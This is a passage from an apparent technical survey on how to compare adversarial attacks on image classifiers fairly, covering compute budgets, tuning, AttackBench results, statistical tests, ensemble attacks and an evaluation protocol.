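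The ranking of attacks also changed with the target. LinBP skips nonlinear layers in the backward pass, while SGM gives more weight to gradients through skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the source, LinBP beat SGM on convolutional and spiking networks, but SGM was better on transformers.

When success required fooling all 18 models, no attack had a success rate above 5.6%, and most were below 1%. Every attack in that study used a single surrogate, so the results can't show how much several would have helped. They do show that the early experiments, which used Inception networks and ResNets as both surrogates and targets, measured an easy kind of transfer. An attacker who knows the target's model type may do well with one similar surrogate. Without that knowledge, using varied surrogates makes it more likely that at least one resembles the target.

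## What makes a comparison between two attacks on the same model fair?

When two attacks target the same known model, it doesn't matter how closely a surrogate resembles the target. The comparison can still be unfair, because published tests often run the attacks with several different settings.

The settings that must match depend on the question. To test whether momentum helps, a researcher must keep everything else the same, including the loss and the step size. If the question is which of two complete attacks is stronger, each can keep its own loss and step rule, because these are part of the attack. In both cases, the attacks need the same images, norm, perturbation budget and compute budget.

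### Settings that can decide the winner

Both attacks should start from the same images, because one sample of images may be easier to attack than another. The evaluator should also check that every perturbed image is within the budget.

It is also possible to hold the wrong quantity equal. In 2020 Ozbulak and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with four kinds of step. They first multiplied every step by the same constant, then repeated the test with steps rescaled so that the absolute changes to all pixels added up to the same total. These are the mean numbers of iterations the attacks needed to produce the target label:

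| Direction of the step | Same constant | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of that gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Gradient of the target's logit | 134 | 80 |
| Gradient of the margin loss | 126 | 95 |

The sign step was the fastest in the first test and the slowest in the second. Its entries are nearly all 1 or −1, while those of a raw gradient are usually much smaller, so the shared constant in the first test gave the sign a much longer step. An evaluator with an l-infinity budget need only give both attacks the same budget and let each use a step size that suits it, without equalising the constant or the step length.

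Starting points and restarts also matter, because each extra start is another chance to find an adversarial example. The evaluator can give both attacks the same number of restarts, or count restarts as computation and let the other attack use the same amount for longer runs.

Both attacks should also save the first image that the model misclassifies, since the model may still correctly classify the last image or the one with the highest cross-entropy.

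Tuning effort is harder to equalise because the final result doesn't show it. If a researcher tries thirty settings for a new attack and runs the old one with its defaults, the new attack may win only because of the extra trials. A fairer procedure is to set some pictures aside for tuning, allow both attacks the same number of trials on them, and then run each attack with its chosen settings on the test pictures. If the settings are chosen on the test pictures instead, an attack can score well partly because one of its settings happened to suit those pictures.

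The trials also take compute. Testing six step sizes at 500 gradient evaluations each takes 3,000 evaluations per tuning picture. Auto-PGD can skip that search because it sets its own step size, and a comparison that doesn't count tuning evaluations omits this advantage.

### What an attack costs

An attack with 100 steps and five restarts uses up to 100 × 5 = 500 gradient evaluations per picture, so describing it only as a 100-step attack leaves out four fifths of that computation. If the attacker also averages ten gradients at every step to deal with a randomised defence, the maximum rises to 5,000.

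Stopping at the first success on each picture lowers the number of evaluations an attack actually uses. Suppose the maximum is 500 per picture, and the attack fools the model on half the pictures after ten steps of its first run but never on the others. It uses 10 evaluations on each picture where it succeeds and 500 on each of the rest, for an average of 255. Papers should report the average as well as the maximum, because a weak attack keeps computing on pictures that a stronger one has already finished.

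A curve of robust accuracy against gradient evaluations shows how quickly an attack makes progress, which a single final accuracy does not. For example, attack A might leave a robust accuracy of 52% after 20 gradient evaluations and 47% after 500, while attack B leaves 60% and then 45%. A would be the better choice for adversarial training, which needs many attacks that each take little compute, and B would be better for a final evaluation.

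The curve also helps show whether an attack has had enough time. If the curve is still falling at the right-hand end, a longer run would probably find more failures. For Auto-PGD, each point on the curve needs a separate run, because the attack places its checkpoints according to the planned number of steps.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tests many attacks under one set of rules. It divides gradient attacks into fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD and Auto-PGD, and minimum-norm attacks, such as FAB, which look for the smallest change to the input that fools the model. Papers usually report success rates for fixed-budget attacks and the typical size of the change for minimum-norm ones, so readers can't compare the two directly.

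AttackBench treats each attack as a finished program and runs it as follows:

1. It wraps the model in code that counts the forward and backward passes made for each picture.
2. It runs the attack with its default settings until the two counts add up to 2,000, which equals 1,000 gradient evaluations.
3. After that, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack's code can finish without crashing but makes no more progress.
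4. It records the smallest successful change from the whole run, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

Forward and backward passes need separate counts because an attack may not make the same number of each. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the original version of FAB made about 317 forward and 1,573 backward passes per image. Counting only iterations or forward passes would make FAB's computation look several times smaller than it was.

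An attack with a fixed perturbation budget has to be run at several budgets to find the smallest one that works. For the l-infinity norm, AttackBench starts at a budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, doubles it after a failure and halves it after a success. Once one budget has failed and another has worked, it repeatedly tries the value halfway between them. The search has ten trials, so each one gets only about 100 gradient evaluations. The results therefore don't show how well Auto-PGD would do with 1,000 evaluations at one known budget, which is the setting many robustness tests would use.

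### The optimality score

AttackBench then plots robust accuracy against the budget for each attack. A stronger attack makes this curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller. To judge how small the area could be, Cinà and colleagues construct an ideal attack that uses the smallest change any tested attack found for each picture.

With $\rho$ for the model's clean accuracy, $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ for its robust accuracy under attack $a$, and $\rho_*(\epsilon)$ for its robust accuracy under the ideal attack, the local optimality score is

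$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - \int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_*(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack fools the model on every picture. An attack that matches the ideal attack scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores zero. Averaging an attack's local scores over several models gives its global optimality.

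For example, take four pictures that the model classifies correctly and two attacks that find these smallest changes:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5.25 | 92% |
| Attack B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 67% |
| Ideal attack | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 100% |

Here $\epsilon_0$ is 8 and the area is the average of the four changes, so A's score is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or 92%. But if the budget is fixed at 6, A fools the model on two pictures and B on three. Smaller changes raise the score over the whole range of budgets, so an attack with a lower score can still be better at the budget that matters to a particular user.

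The score also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. The ideal attack is only the best combination found so far, and smaller changes may exist. If someone adds an attack that finds them, the scores of the older attacks will fall.

### What the ranking shows

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations from six public libraries and the original developers' code. They report 20 different attacks in their text but list 22 in their table. They attacked five CIFAR-10 models on the full test set and four ImageNet models on 5,000 images. All the attacks were untargeted except the targeted version of Auto-PGD.

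These are some of the l-infinity scores on CIFAR-10. The masked model uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes gradients unreliable. The averages for PGD and FAB are calculated from the scores on each model.

| Attack | Undefended model | Masked model | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 99.5% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 99.0% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 98.4% | 83.5% | 94.6% |
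| PGD | 96.9% | 81.9% | 93.2% |
| FAB | 97.7% | 0.8% | 77.7% |
| FGSM | 56.2% | 51.8% | 62.9% |

Auto-PGD beat PGD by about two points on the undefended model and by 11 on the masked one. FAB also beat PGD on the undefended model but was almost useless on the masked one, where it usually needed a very large change to cause a mistake. A ranking based only on ordinary models would not have shown this weakness.

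Targeted Auto-PGD also came first on ImageNet under the l-infinity norm, with 99.2%. Under the l2 norm, a minimum-norm attack called DDN came first on ImageNet and tied with Auto-PGD for first on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so even the best one missed some smaller changes that other attacks found.

Cinà and colleagues point out that none of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. This supports Croce and Hein's case for shrinking the step size, but it isn't a controlled test, because the attacks also differ in other ways. MIM isn't in the benchmark, so the ranking doesn't show whether momentum gives it an advantage over PGD.

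The ranking also doesn't measure how much tuning would improve each attack, because nearly all of them ran with their default settings. This treats the attacks alike but favours those whose defaults happen to suit these models. An attack with a low score might do much better after an hour of tuning, or might not improve at all.

### One attack, several programs

Programs with the same name can also have different default settings. Under the l-infinity norm, the original Auto-PGD averaged 97.5% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a widely used library, averaged 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues found that ART's version makes five random starts by default and the original makes one. Extra restarts can only help in an ordinary test at one budget, but under AttackBench's cap they used up the passes before the search reached the smaller budgets.

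The gap was larger under the l1 norm, at 90.9% against about 26%. But the 90.9% comes from a version of Auto-PGD designed for that norm, which the benchmark lists as a separate attack, so restarts may not explain the whole difference.

On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD had an l-infinity score of 39.1%, compared with 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. The original uses cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib uses DLR, but the choice of loss usually makes a far smaller difference than 58 points, and on CIFAR-10 the same two programs scored 97.5% and about 96%. Something else probably went wrong on ImageNet, and only running both programs with the same loss could show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

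Some programs didn't actually carry out the attack. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the share of images the model gets wrong without any attack. Its reported score was still 66%, although the formula should give zero to an attack that changes nothing. When the researchers ran attacks on one image at a time instead of in batches, this version was among the best, at about 98.5%.

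Cinà and colleagues also found programs that crashed on certain inputs. On the project's website, they warn that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. Anyone who reports that a new attack beats an old one should therefore first check that the old attack's implementation reproduces a known result, and then name its library and version.

### When a step costs less than a step

Counting gradient evaluations works well if every evaluation takes about the same amount of computation. This isn't true of Spiking-PGD, an attack designed by Hou and colleagues. They noticed that successive steps of PGD give the model's layers almost the same inputs. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the input to the 17th layer changed by 47% between the first two steps they compared and by only 12% three steps later. The first layer's input never changed by much more than 1%.

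Spiking-PGD therefore recomputes a layer's output only if the layer's input has changed by more than a chosen threshold, and otherwise reuses the output from the previous step. A reused output doesn't depend on the current picture, so ordinary software would give it a gradient of zero and the attack would stall. To prevent this, the attack passes the gradient that arrives at the reused output back through the layer as if the layer had just computed that output.

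The researchers measure computation as a percentage of the operations in a full 20-step attack. PGD with ten steps uses 50%. Spiking-PGD can run all 20 steps with the same 50% if it skips half of the operations. With equal computation by this measure, Spiking-PGD lowered accuracy more than PGD, iterated FGSM and MIM did on all three image datasets, and its lead was largest when little computation was allowed. Adversarial training with Spiking-PGD nearly matched the accuracy of training with PGD while using less than 30% of the computation.

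Comparing the attacks at 20 steps each would hide this advantage, because Spiking-PGD does less work per step. But the share of operations doesn't measure all of the work either. The attack also stores old outputs and checks every layer for changes, and the backward pass still sends a gradient through the reused layers. If the published measure counts only forward operations, the real reduction in work is smaller than it looks. Clock time would include all of this, but it also depends on the hardware and how efficient the code is, so it is best to report both gradient evaluations and clock time.

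The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that skips the backward pass and estimates the gradient from values inside the network. On one language model, this lowered the success rate of FGSM from 12.6% to 6.8%, but produced over six times as many successes per second because the attack ran much faster.

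### Is the difference larger than chance?

A success rate measured on a sample of pictures is only an estimate. If an attack succeeds on a share $p$ of $n$ pictures drawn at random, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 pictures and a success rate of 74%, the formula gives a margin of 2.7 percentage points either way, or 71.3% to 76.7%. With 100 pictures the margin grows to 8.6 points, and with 10,000 it shrinks to 0.9. The formula fails when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. If an attack succeeds on all 1,000 pictures, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%.

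Now suppose a second attack succeeds on 76% of the same 1,000 pictures. A picture that is easy for one attack is usually easy for the other, so we should compare the attacks using only the pictures on which exactly one succeeds. If we instead treated the results as two separate samples, the margin for the difference would be 3.8 points, and a lead of two points could well be chance.

Here are two ways in which the same totals could arise:

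| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 730 | 540 |
| Only the first succeeds | 10 | 200 |
| Only the second succeeds | 30 | 220 |
| Neither succeeds | 230 | 40 |
| First attack's total | 740 | 760 − 20 = 740 |
| Second attack's total | 760 | 760 |

McNemar's test, a paired test, calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one between the two middle counts. In case 1, the second attack wins on 30 of the 40 pictures where the results differ. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 0.2% of the time, so the second attack is very probably better on pictures of this kind. In case 2, it wins on 220 of 420, and a coin would give a split at least that uneven about 35% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone, so a paper needs to report how often each attack succeeds where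 the other fails.

AttackBench allows such tests because it saves each picture's result with a code that identifies the picture. But its published tables have no confidence intervals, and the two versions of Auto-PGD at the top of the CIFAR-10 table are only 0.1 points apart. There is no simple formula for the confidence interval of a score like optimality, but a researcher can estimate one with a bootstrap, by repeatedly drawing pictures from the sample with replacement and measuring how much the score varies. Ciosek and colleagues did this for their success rates and speeds.

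These margins cover only the choice of pictures. An attack with random starts gives slightly different results each time, so the evaluator should also repeat it with new starting points and report the spread. If the evaluator counts the attack on a picture as successful when any repeat succeeds, the repeats become restarts, and the total should include their computation. The evaluator also has to attack more models to find out whether the result holds for them, since testing more pictures on the same model can't show that.

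## How can an attack built on one model be compared fairly with an attack built on several?

An attack on one model and an attack on several may have different goals, and each step of the multi-model attack takes more computation. A comparison that overlooks either difference can make an ensemble look more robust than it is, or a new attack look stronger than it is.

### An attacker who ignores half the defence

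In an ImageNet example that Mahmood and colleagues gave in 2021, an attack built on the transformer alone always fools the transformer and fools the BiT model 26.3% of the time. It therefore succeeds 63.15% of the time against an ensemble that picks one of the two models at random. The transformer alone has a robust accuracy of zero, while the ensemble seems to have 36.85%.

This gain comes entirely from the choice of attack. The attacker never computed a gradient of the BiT model, whose robust accuracy is also zero when PGD or MIM attacks it directly. Attacking both models together with SAGA reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to about 13%, according to the paper's supplement.

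Counting an attack as successful only when it fools every model in the ensemble doesn't correct the mistake. By that rule, the attack on the transformer succeeds on 26.3% of pictures, so adding the BiT model seems to protect the other 73.7%, twice as many as before. Only a stronger attack can show that this protection isn't real.

The scoring rule affects how the two attacks compare. When one of two models is chosen at random, an attack that always fools one of them scores at least 50%, even if it never fools the other. SAGA leads the single-model attack by about 24 points under random choice and by at least 48 points under all-member success.

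The rule can also change which attack scores higher. Suppose one attack fools model A on every picture and model B on 30%, while another fools both models on the same 60% of pictures. The first attack scores higher under random choice (65% against 60%) but lower under all-member success (30% against 60%).

A single-model attacker may also know only the transformer, or may know both models but use only one. Comparing a multi-model attack with an attacker who knows only the transformer measures how much knowing the second model's weights helps. Judging the multi-model method itself requires a baseline with the same knowledge. In a white-box test, even a simple baseline attack can therefore use every member's gradients and check its images against every member.

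### Which success rule to use

Xu and colleagues compare all-member success, which they call the "all" rule, with an "any" rule that requires only one member to be wrong.

They prefer "all" for three reasons:

- Adding a model that is always wrong raises the "any" success rate to 100%, even if another member classifies every picture correctly.
- The "all" rule assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which the defender finds the correct member whenever there is one.
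- If no member outputs the correct label, no vote among them can recover it.

The last reason applies to ensembles that vote, but not to every ensemble. Suppose two members give cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) for a picture of a cat. Both members are wrong, but the average probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so an ensemble that uses these averages correctly classifies the picture as a cat. All-member success can therefore overstate how often an attack fools such an ensemble.

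The "all" rule can also understate an attack's success, because it counts an attack as a failure unless every member is fooled. In tests of MORA on ensembles of eight models, Yu and colleagues found that fooling three members could be enough to fool the ensemble when it averaged probabilities, and two when it averaged logits.

A very robust model can cause problems in an ensemble, as a weak one can. All-member success may fall almost to zero for every attack, which makes the attacks hard to tell apart.

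An evaluator testing an attack on a particular ensemble should judge success by that ensemble's combined prediction. Counting the attack as successful only if it fools every member makes more sense when the evaluator wants to know whether it can fool the whole set of models, regardless of how a defender might combine them.

The attack's stopping rule should match the success rule. A single-model attack normally stops as soon as its own model is wrong, when the picture may have barely crossed that model's decision boundary. If the comparison uses all-member success, the attack should continue until every member is wrong or its compute budget runs out. Otherwise it may stop a few steps before it would have succeeded.

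### Which pictures to count

Testing on pictures that some members of an ensemble already get wrong can make a single-model attack look stronger. Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures. Models A and B both classify 700 correctly, only A is right on 100, only B is right on 150, and both are wrong on 50. An attack on A makes A wrong on every picture. It also makes B wrong on 20% of the pictures B had classified correctly, and B stays wrong on the pictures it had already misclassified.

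| Before the attack | Pictures | Both wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 140 |
| Only A right | 100 | 100 |
| Only B right | 150 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 320 |

All-member success is 20% on the 700 pictures that both models classified correctly and 32% on the whole test set. An attack that always fools both models scores 100% on either set, so using the whole test set reduces its lead from 80 points to 68.

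It is better to compare attacks only on pictures that every member of the ensemble classifies correctly, but the sample then depends on the ensemble. Two of the spiking networks that Xu and colleagues attacked, one trained with generated pictures and one with friendly adversarial training, have clean accuracies of 41.0% and 40.8% on CIFAR-100. Both can be right on at most 40.8% of the test set, so the success rates for that pair leave out at least 59.2% of it. The TIC and HIRE networks have clean accuracies of 72.1% and 66.1%, so the sample for that pair can include many pictures that the first pair gets wrong. If an attack succeeds more often on one pair than on the other, the difference may partly reflect the choice of pictures.

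To measure the effect of adding a third model to a pair, an evaluator should attack the pair and the trio on the same pictures, using only those that all three models classify correctly. To judge the defence, the evaluator should include the whole test set, because a user also cares about the clean pictures the defence gets wrong.

### Equal steps and equal cost

An attack that takes $T$ steps on $M$ models needs $M \times T$ gradient evaluations. With three models, 100 steps take 300 evaluations, compared with 100 for an attack on one model. These invented results show how much the comparison depends on what we hold equal:

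| Attack | Steps | Gradient evaluations per picture | All-member success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Model A only | 300 | 300 | 21% |
| A, B and C separately, best result for each picture | 100 on each | 300 | 31% |
| A, B and C together | 33 | 99 | 38% |
| A, B and C together | 100 | 300 | 45% |

At 100 steps each, the multi-model attack leads 45% to 20%. This comparison shows what an attacker with no limit on computation gains from two more gradients per step. Some of the 25-point difference might come from the extra computation.

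An attacker with enough computation for a joint attack could instead attack each model separately, so comparing attacks at equal numbers of evaluations shows how best to use a fixed amount of computation. The joint attack leads by 45% to 31% at 300 evaluations each, and by 38% to 20% at only about 100. If it had won at equal steps but lost at equal evaluations, its advantage would have come from extra computation rather than from its method.

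Counting gradient evaluations is fair only if the models take about equally long to run. If computing a gradient on C takes eight times as long as on A or B, a joint step on all three takes as long as ten steps on A. In that case, the evaluator should weight each model's gradient evaluations by that model's measured running time.

Checking the other members also takes computation. A joint attack already gets every member's prediction from the forward passes it uses to compute gradients. An attack on A that also checks B and C needs two extra forward passes at every step. If a forward pass takes about as long as a backward one, 100 such steps take as long as 200 gradient evaluations.

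Xu and colleagues ran one attack both ways, though they didn't present it as a test of this question. It was the input-diversity attack that came close to MDSE on an ordinary VGG-16 and a spiking ResNet-18. These are the all-member success rates on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | 19 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on one model | 16.4% | 15.4% |
| Auto-PGD on one model | 15.3% | 15.0% |
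| Input diversity on one model | 24.9% | 23.3% |
| Input diversity on both models | 82.8% | 86.6% |

Forty steps on one model take 40 gradient evaluations, and 19 steps on two models take 38. With this nearly equal number of evaluations, the attack built on both models succeeded on 82.8% of pictures, compared with 23.3% for the attack built on one.

The amounts of computation aren't quite equal, because the spiking network processes each picture over several time steps, so its gradients take longer to compute. But doubling the number of attack steps on one model slightly lowered all-member success for all three attacks, so more steps would be unlikely to close a gap of almost 60 points. This is strong evidence that a second model's gradients can help far more than extra computation on the first. However, it comes from only one pair of undefended models, which may have unusually little in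 common.

### A ladder of baselines

A multi-model attack can beat a single-model attack without being a good multi-model attack. An evaluator can find out how good it is by comparing it with a series of baselines, roughly from the simplest to the most elaborate:

1. the best attack on one member
2. the best of the members' separate attacks for each picture
3. Auto-PGD on the ensemble's combined output
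4. an attack on all the members' losses with equal weights
5. the same attack with fixed weights, tuned on separate pictures
6. an attack whose weights adapt as it runs

Comparing the new attack with each simpler attack in the ladder tests a simpler explanation for its success. The attacks won't always rank in this order, since an attack that weights all members equally can do worse than a good attack on one member.

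Papers often attack each member of an ensemble separately and report whichever attack did better overall, as Xu and colleagues did. But an attacker who knows every member can run all the attacks and keep whichever one works on each picture. If an attack on A fools both models on pictures 1 to 10 and an attack on B fools both on pictures 11 to 18, the better single attack has ten successes, but choosing between them for each picture gives eighteen. Running $T$ steps on each of $M$ members takes $M \times T$ gradient evaluations, the same number as a joint attack with $T$ steps.

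None of the SAGA results include this baseline, but the transfer rates of Mahmood and colleagues give an upper limit for it. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the transformer fooled the BiT model on 44.7% of pictures, so it can't have fooled both models on more than that. The attack on the BiT model fooled the transformer on 13.7%. Choosing the better attack for each picture can therefore fool both on at most 58.4%. The last column uses the ranges calculated earlier from SAGA's results with tuned weights:

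| Test set | Attack on transformer, BiT fooled | Attack on BiT, transformer fooled | Better attack for each picture | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.7% | 13.7% | at most 58.4% | 48.0–72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.0% | 26.3% | at most 76.3% | 68.8–83.3% |
| ImageNet | 26.3% | 13.5% | at most 39.8% | 74.7–86.7% |

On ImageNet, SAGA is clearly better than any choice between the two separate attacks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ranges overlap, so the published figures don't prove that SAGA is better. The comparison is also rough because the transfer tests and the SAGA tests may have used different images.

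Auto-PGD can attack the ensemble's combined output, treating the whole ensemble as one large model. Anyone with a standard attack library can run this baseline, so a new method should beat it. If the ensemble picks a member at random, the attacker can use the average of the members' probabilities instead. But an averaged softmax can hide the gradient, so a weak result from this baseline doesn't prove that the ensemble is hard to attack. The evaluator should also try averaged logits, which don't pass through the softmax.

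Weighting all models equally is an easy baseline to beat when one model's gradients are much larger than another's. For SAGA, Mahmood and colleagues report best ratios of transformer weight to convolutional weight that range from 1:99 to about 5,000:1. An evaluator could cover this range with nine settings, one for each power of ten from 1:10,000 to 10,000:1.

With two models, 40 steps and 200 tuning pictures, that search takes 144,000 gradient evaluations, while attacking 1,000 test pictures with the chosen weights takes 80,000. Three models have two independent ratios, so the search has 81 settings and takes nearly two million evaluations. Adaptive weights may be useful even if they perform no better than tuned ones, because they avoid most of the search. But they may also have settings to tune. Xu and colleagues used two learning rates for MDSE's weights, 10,000 and 100,000, and the evaluator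 should count the computation spent choosing between them.

Neither the SAGA paper nor the MDSE paper mentions using a separate set of images for tuning. Xu and colleagues ran each attack with several combinations of surrogate gradients and reported the best result, so their success rates may be a little too high.

### Changing one component at a time

An evaluator can credit an improvement to adaptive weights only after comparing them with equal and tuned weights, using the same loss, starting points, momentum and step rule. This is harder with Auto-PGD than with a fixed schedule because Auto-PGD changes its step size according to whether the loss has risen.

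Suppose two members of an ensemble have losses of 2 and 0, and the attack changes their weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9). The weighted loss drops from 1 to 0.2, although the picture hasn't changed. Auto-PGD would count this drop as a lack of progress and might halve its step size. The evaluator could instead measure progress by the smallest margin loss among the members, which doesn't depend on the weights. A step schedule fixed in advance, like MORA's, also avoids the problem.

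The number of steps can also affect the result. Yu and colleagues compared MORA with a version that didn't adjust its weights, on DVERGE ensembles of three and eight members and a GAL ensemble of eight. The version without adjustment was faster at first but made little progress after about ten iterations, while MORA kept improving, so a test with only a few steps would have favoured the simpler attack.

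Two changes can also depend on each other. Xu and colleagues attacked a pair of adversarially trained spiking networks for CIFAR-10 with one surrogate gradient and with seven:

| Weights | One surrogate gradient | Seven surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (SAGA) | 21.0% | 20.4% |
| Adjusted (MDSE) | 23.2% | 29.7% |

Compared with the original attack (top left), adding surrogate gradients alone lowered all-member success by 0.6 points and adjusting the weights alone raised it by 2.2, but making both changes raised it by 8.7. Testing each change only on the original attack would have made both look nearly useless. When an attack has two new parts, the evaluator should therefore run all four combinations. The paper doesn't explain how SAGA used seven surrogate gradients, so the top right figure may not be fully comparable with the one below it.

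### Judging the published comparisons

The table applies these rules to the main tests of four multi-model attacks. Min-max is the attack that Wang and colleagues designed.

| | SAGA | MDSE | MORA | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rule | Random choice between members | All-member success | The ensemble's own answer | All-member success |
| Fits the attack's goal? | No, SAGA tries to fool every member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
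| Pictures | 1,000 classified correctly | 1,000 classified correctly | Whole test set | Apparently the whole test set |
| Single-model baseline | Better member for the pair | Better member for the pair | None | None |
| Main multi-model baselines | Unweighted gradients | SAGA with equal weights; input diversity on one pair | PGD and AutoAttack on the combined output | Equal, clipped and hand-set weights |
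| Equal cost? | No | No | Yes, against PGD | Yes, against equal weights |
| Effect of weights tested separately? | Yes, equal against tuned | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Only the SAGA and MDSE tests include single-model attacks, and in both, those attacks get less computation than the multi-model attack. MDSE's lead over single-model attacks is still convincing on most undefended pairs, because the gaps are very large and extra steps on one model didn't help in the test above. Its advantage over other multi-model attacks is much less certain, because it was usually compared only with attacks that weight the models equally.

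The MORA and min-max tests compare multi-model attacks with each other. They are good evidence of how to combine several gradients, but they don't measure how much an attacker gains by using several instead of one. Of the four tests, only MORA's includes a standard attack on the combined output, and none reports the best separate attack for each picture.

Because of these differences, the four attacks also can't be ranked by their published success rates. An 80% success rate means something different depending on whether the attack had to fool every member, a random member or the ensemble's combined answer. The models and perturbation budgets differ as well.

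### Is an ensemble more robust than one model of the same size?

So far the models have stayed fixed while the attack changed, but a developer has to choose the model. With enough memory and computation for two networks, the developer can build an ensemble or train one larger network, and needs to know which will withstand attacks better. Comparing the ensemble with one of its own members would be unfair because the ensemble is larger.

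Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, made the comparison on CIFAR-10. The standard network was a Wide ResNet with a width factor of 10, and the large one had a width factor of 15, which gave it roughly as many parameters as two standard networks. They trained one ensemble of two networks separately and another together. Training together meant attacking the ensemble's averaged probabilities and updating both networks to resist the result. These are the accuracies after 500 attack steps with an l-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

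| Model, all adversarially trained | Relative size | Iterated FGSM | PGD with the Adam optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard network | 1 | 46% | 44% |
| One large network | about 2 | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | 2 | 49% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained together | 2 | 55% | 52% |

Under the stronger attack for each model, the jointly trained ensemble was five points more robust than the large network. The separately trained ensemble was no better than the large network, so joint training seems to explain the gain. Adversarial training was also essential, since an ensemble of two ordinarily trained networks kept only 2% accuracy under the same PGD attack.

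Here, a step on the ensemble takes about as much computation as a step on the large network. The ensemble step needs one gradient from each of the two standard networks, while the other needs one gradient from a model about twice the size of a standard network. It is therefore reasonable to count each as a single step. Counting gradient evaluations instead would wrongly suggest that the ensemble took twice as much computation to attack.

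Grefenstette and colleagues may not have used the strongest attack on the two-network ensemble. It averages its members' probabilities, so the softmax could have hidden part of the gradient. They tested this on an ensemble of four jointly trained networks by attacking the members' logits with a margin loss, doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. Accuracy fell to 49.7%, compared with about 52% under a 20-step attack. If the two-network ensemble lost as much, its lead over the large network would shrink to about three points. The large network might also lose accuracy under the margin loss, but they don't report that test.

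Of the objectives they tried on the four-network ensemble, averaging the members' losses worked best. Attacking one random member at each step was slightly weaker, and following the member with the maximum loss was much weaker. Under their definition of the loss, the member with the maximum loss is presumably the hardest to fool. The result fits the ensemble's rule of averaging probabilities, because an attacker can change the average without fooling the hardest member. Clipping each member's loss also weakened the attack.

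Attacking the members one at a time would have been a poor test of this ensemble. The researchers measured each member's accuracy under its own attack:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 63.8% | 34.4% |
| Member 2 | 79.1% | 43.9% |
| Member 3 | 69.1% | 38.7% |
| Member 4 | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| Ensemble, averaged probabilities | 87.6% | 49.7% |
| Ensemble, averaged logits | 86.4% | 48.7% |

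The ensemble was more robust than its best member. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member may be most confident on the images where it is robust, and so have more influence on those images, but they didn't test this. Averaging the logits gave a similar result, which is some evidence that the softmax wasn't masking the gradients much.

The experiment predates Auto-PGD and MORA, either of which might find more failures. Two later studies of adversarially trained ensembles don't settle the matter, because both compared models of different total size. In 2022 Yu and colleagues found that DVERGE ensembles became less robust as they gained members, and in 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag found that five jointly trained networks were more robust than one. In a new test, the ensemble and the large network should have the same total size and training computation, and each should be trained several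 times, because a gap of a few points could come from a lucky training run.

Each model should also be tested with several attacks, and a picture should count as robust only if all of them fail. For the ensemble, these should include attacks on the combined output and on the members' losses. The large network has no separate members, so its share of the computation can go to targeted runs and restarts.

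### A protocol

An evaluator comparing a single-model attack with a multi-model attack could proceed as follows:

1. **Define success before running anything.** Use the ensemble's own decision rule if the test concerns a particular ensemble, and all-member success if it concerns a set of models.
2. **Choose the pictures.** From those that every member classifies correctly, draw 200 for tuning and at least 1,000 others for testing. Report what share of the whole test set every member gets right. If the test is also meant to judge the defence, attack the whole test set as well.
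3. **Set the limits.** Give every attack the same norm, perturbation budget and maximum computation per picture, such as 1,000 gradient evaluations, weighted by each model's running time. Include any extra passes for checking members, adjusting weights or choosing surrogate gradients.
4. **Tune each attack equally.** Allow the same amount of computation on the tuning pictures, then keep the chosen settings for the test. Report the tuning computation separately.
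5. **Run every baseline on the ladder.** Use one loss and one step schedule for the attacks that differ only in their weights. Let Auto-PGD keep its own step rule when it attacks the combined output.
6. **Stop at the right point.** End each attack at the first picture that meets the success rule from the first step, and save that picture. Use a separate program to check its budget and every member's answer.
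7. **Plot success against computation.** Mark the points where the attacks have taken equal numbers of steps, so that readers can make both comparisons from one graph.
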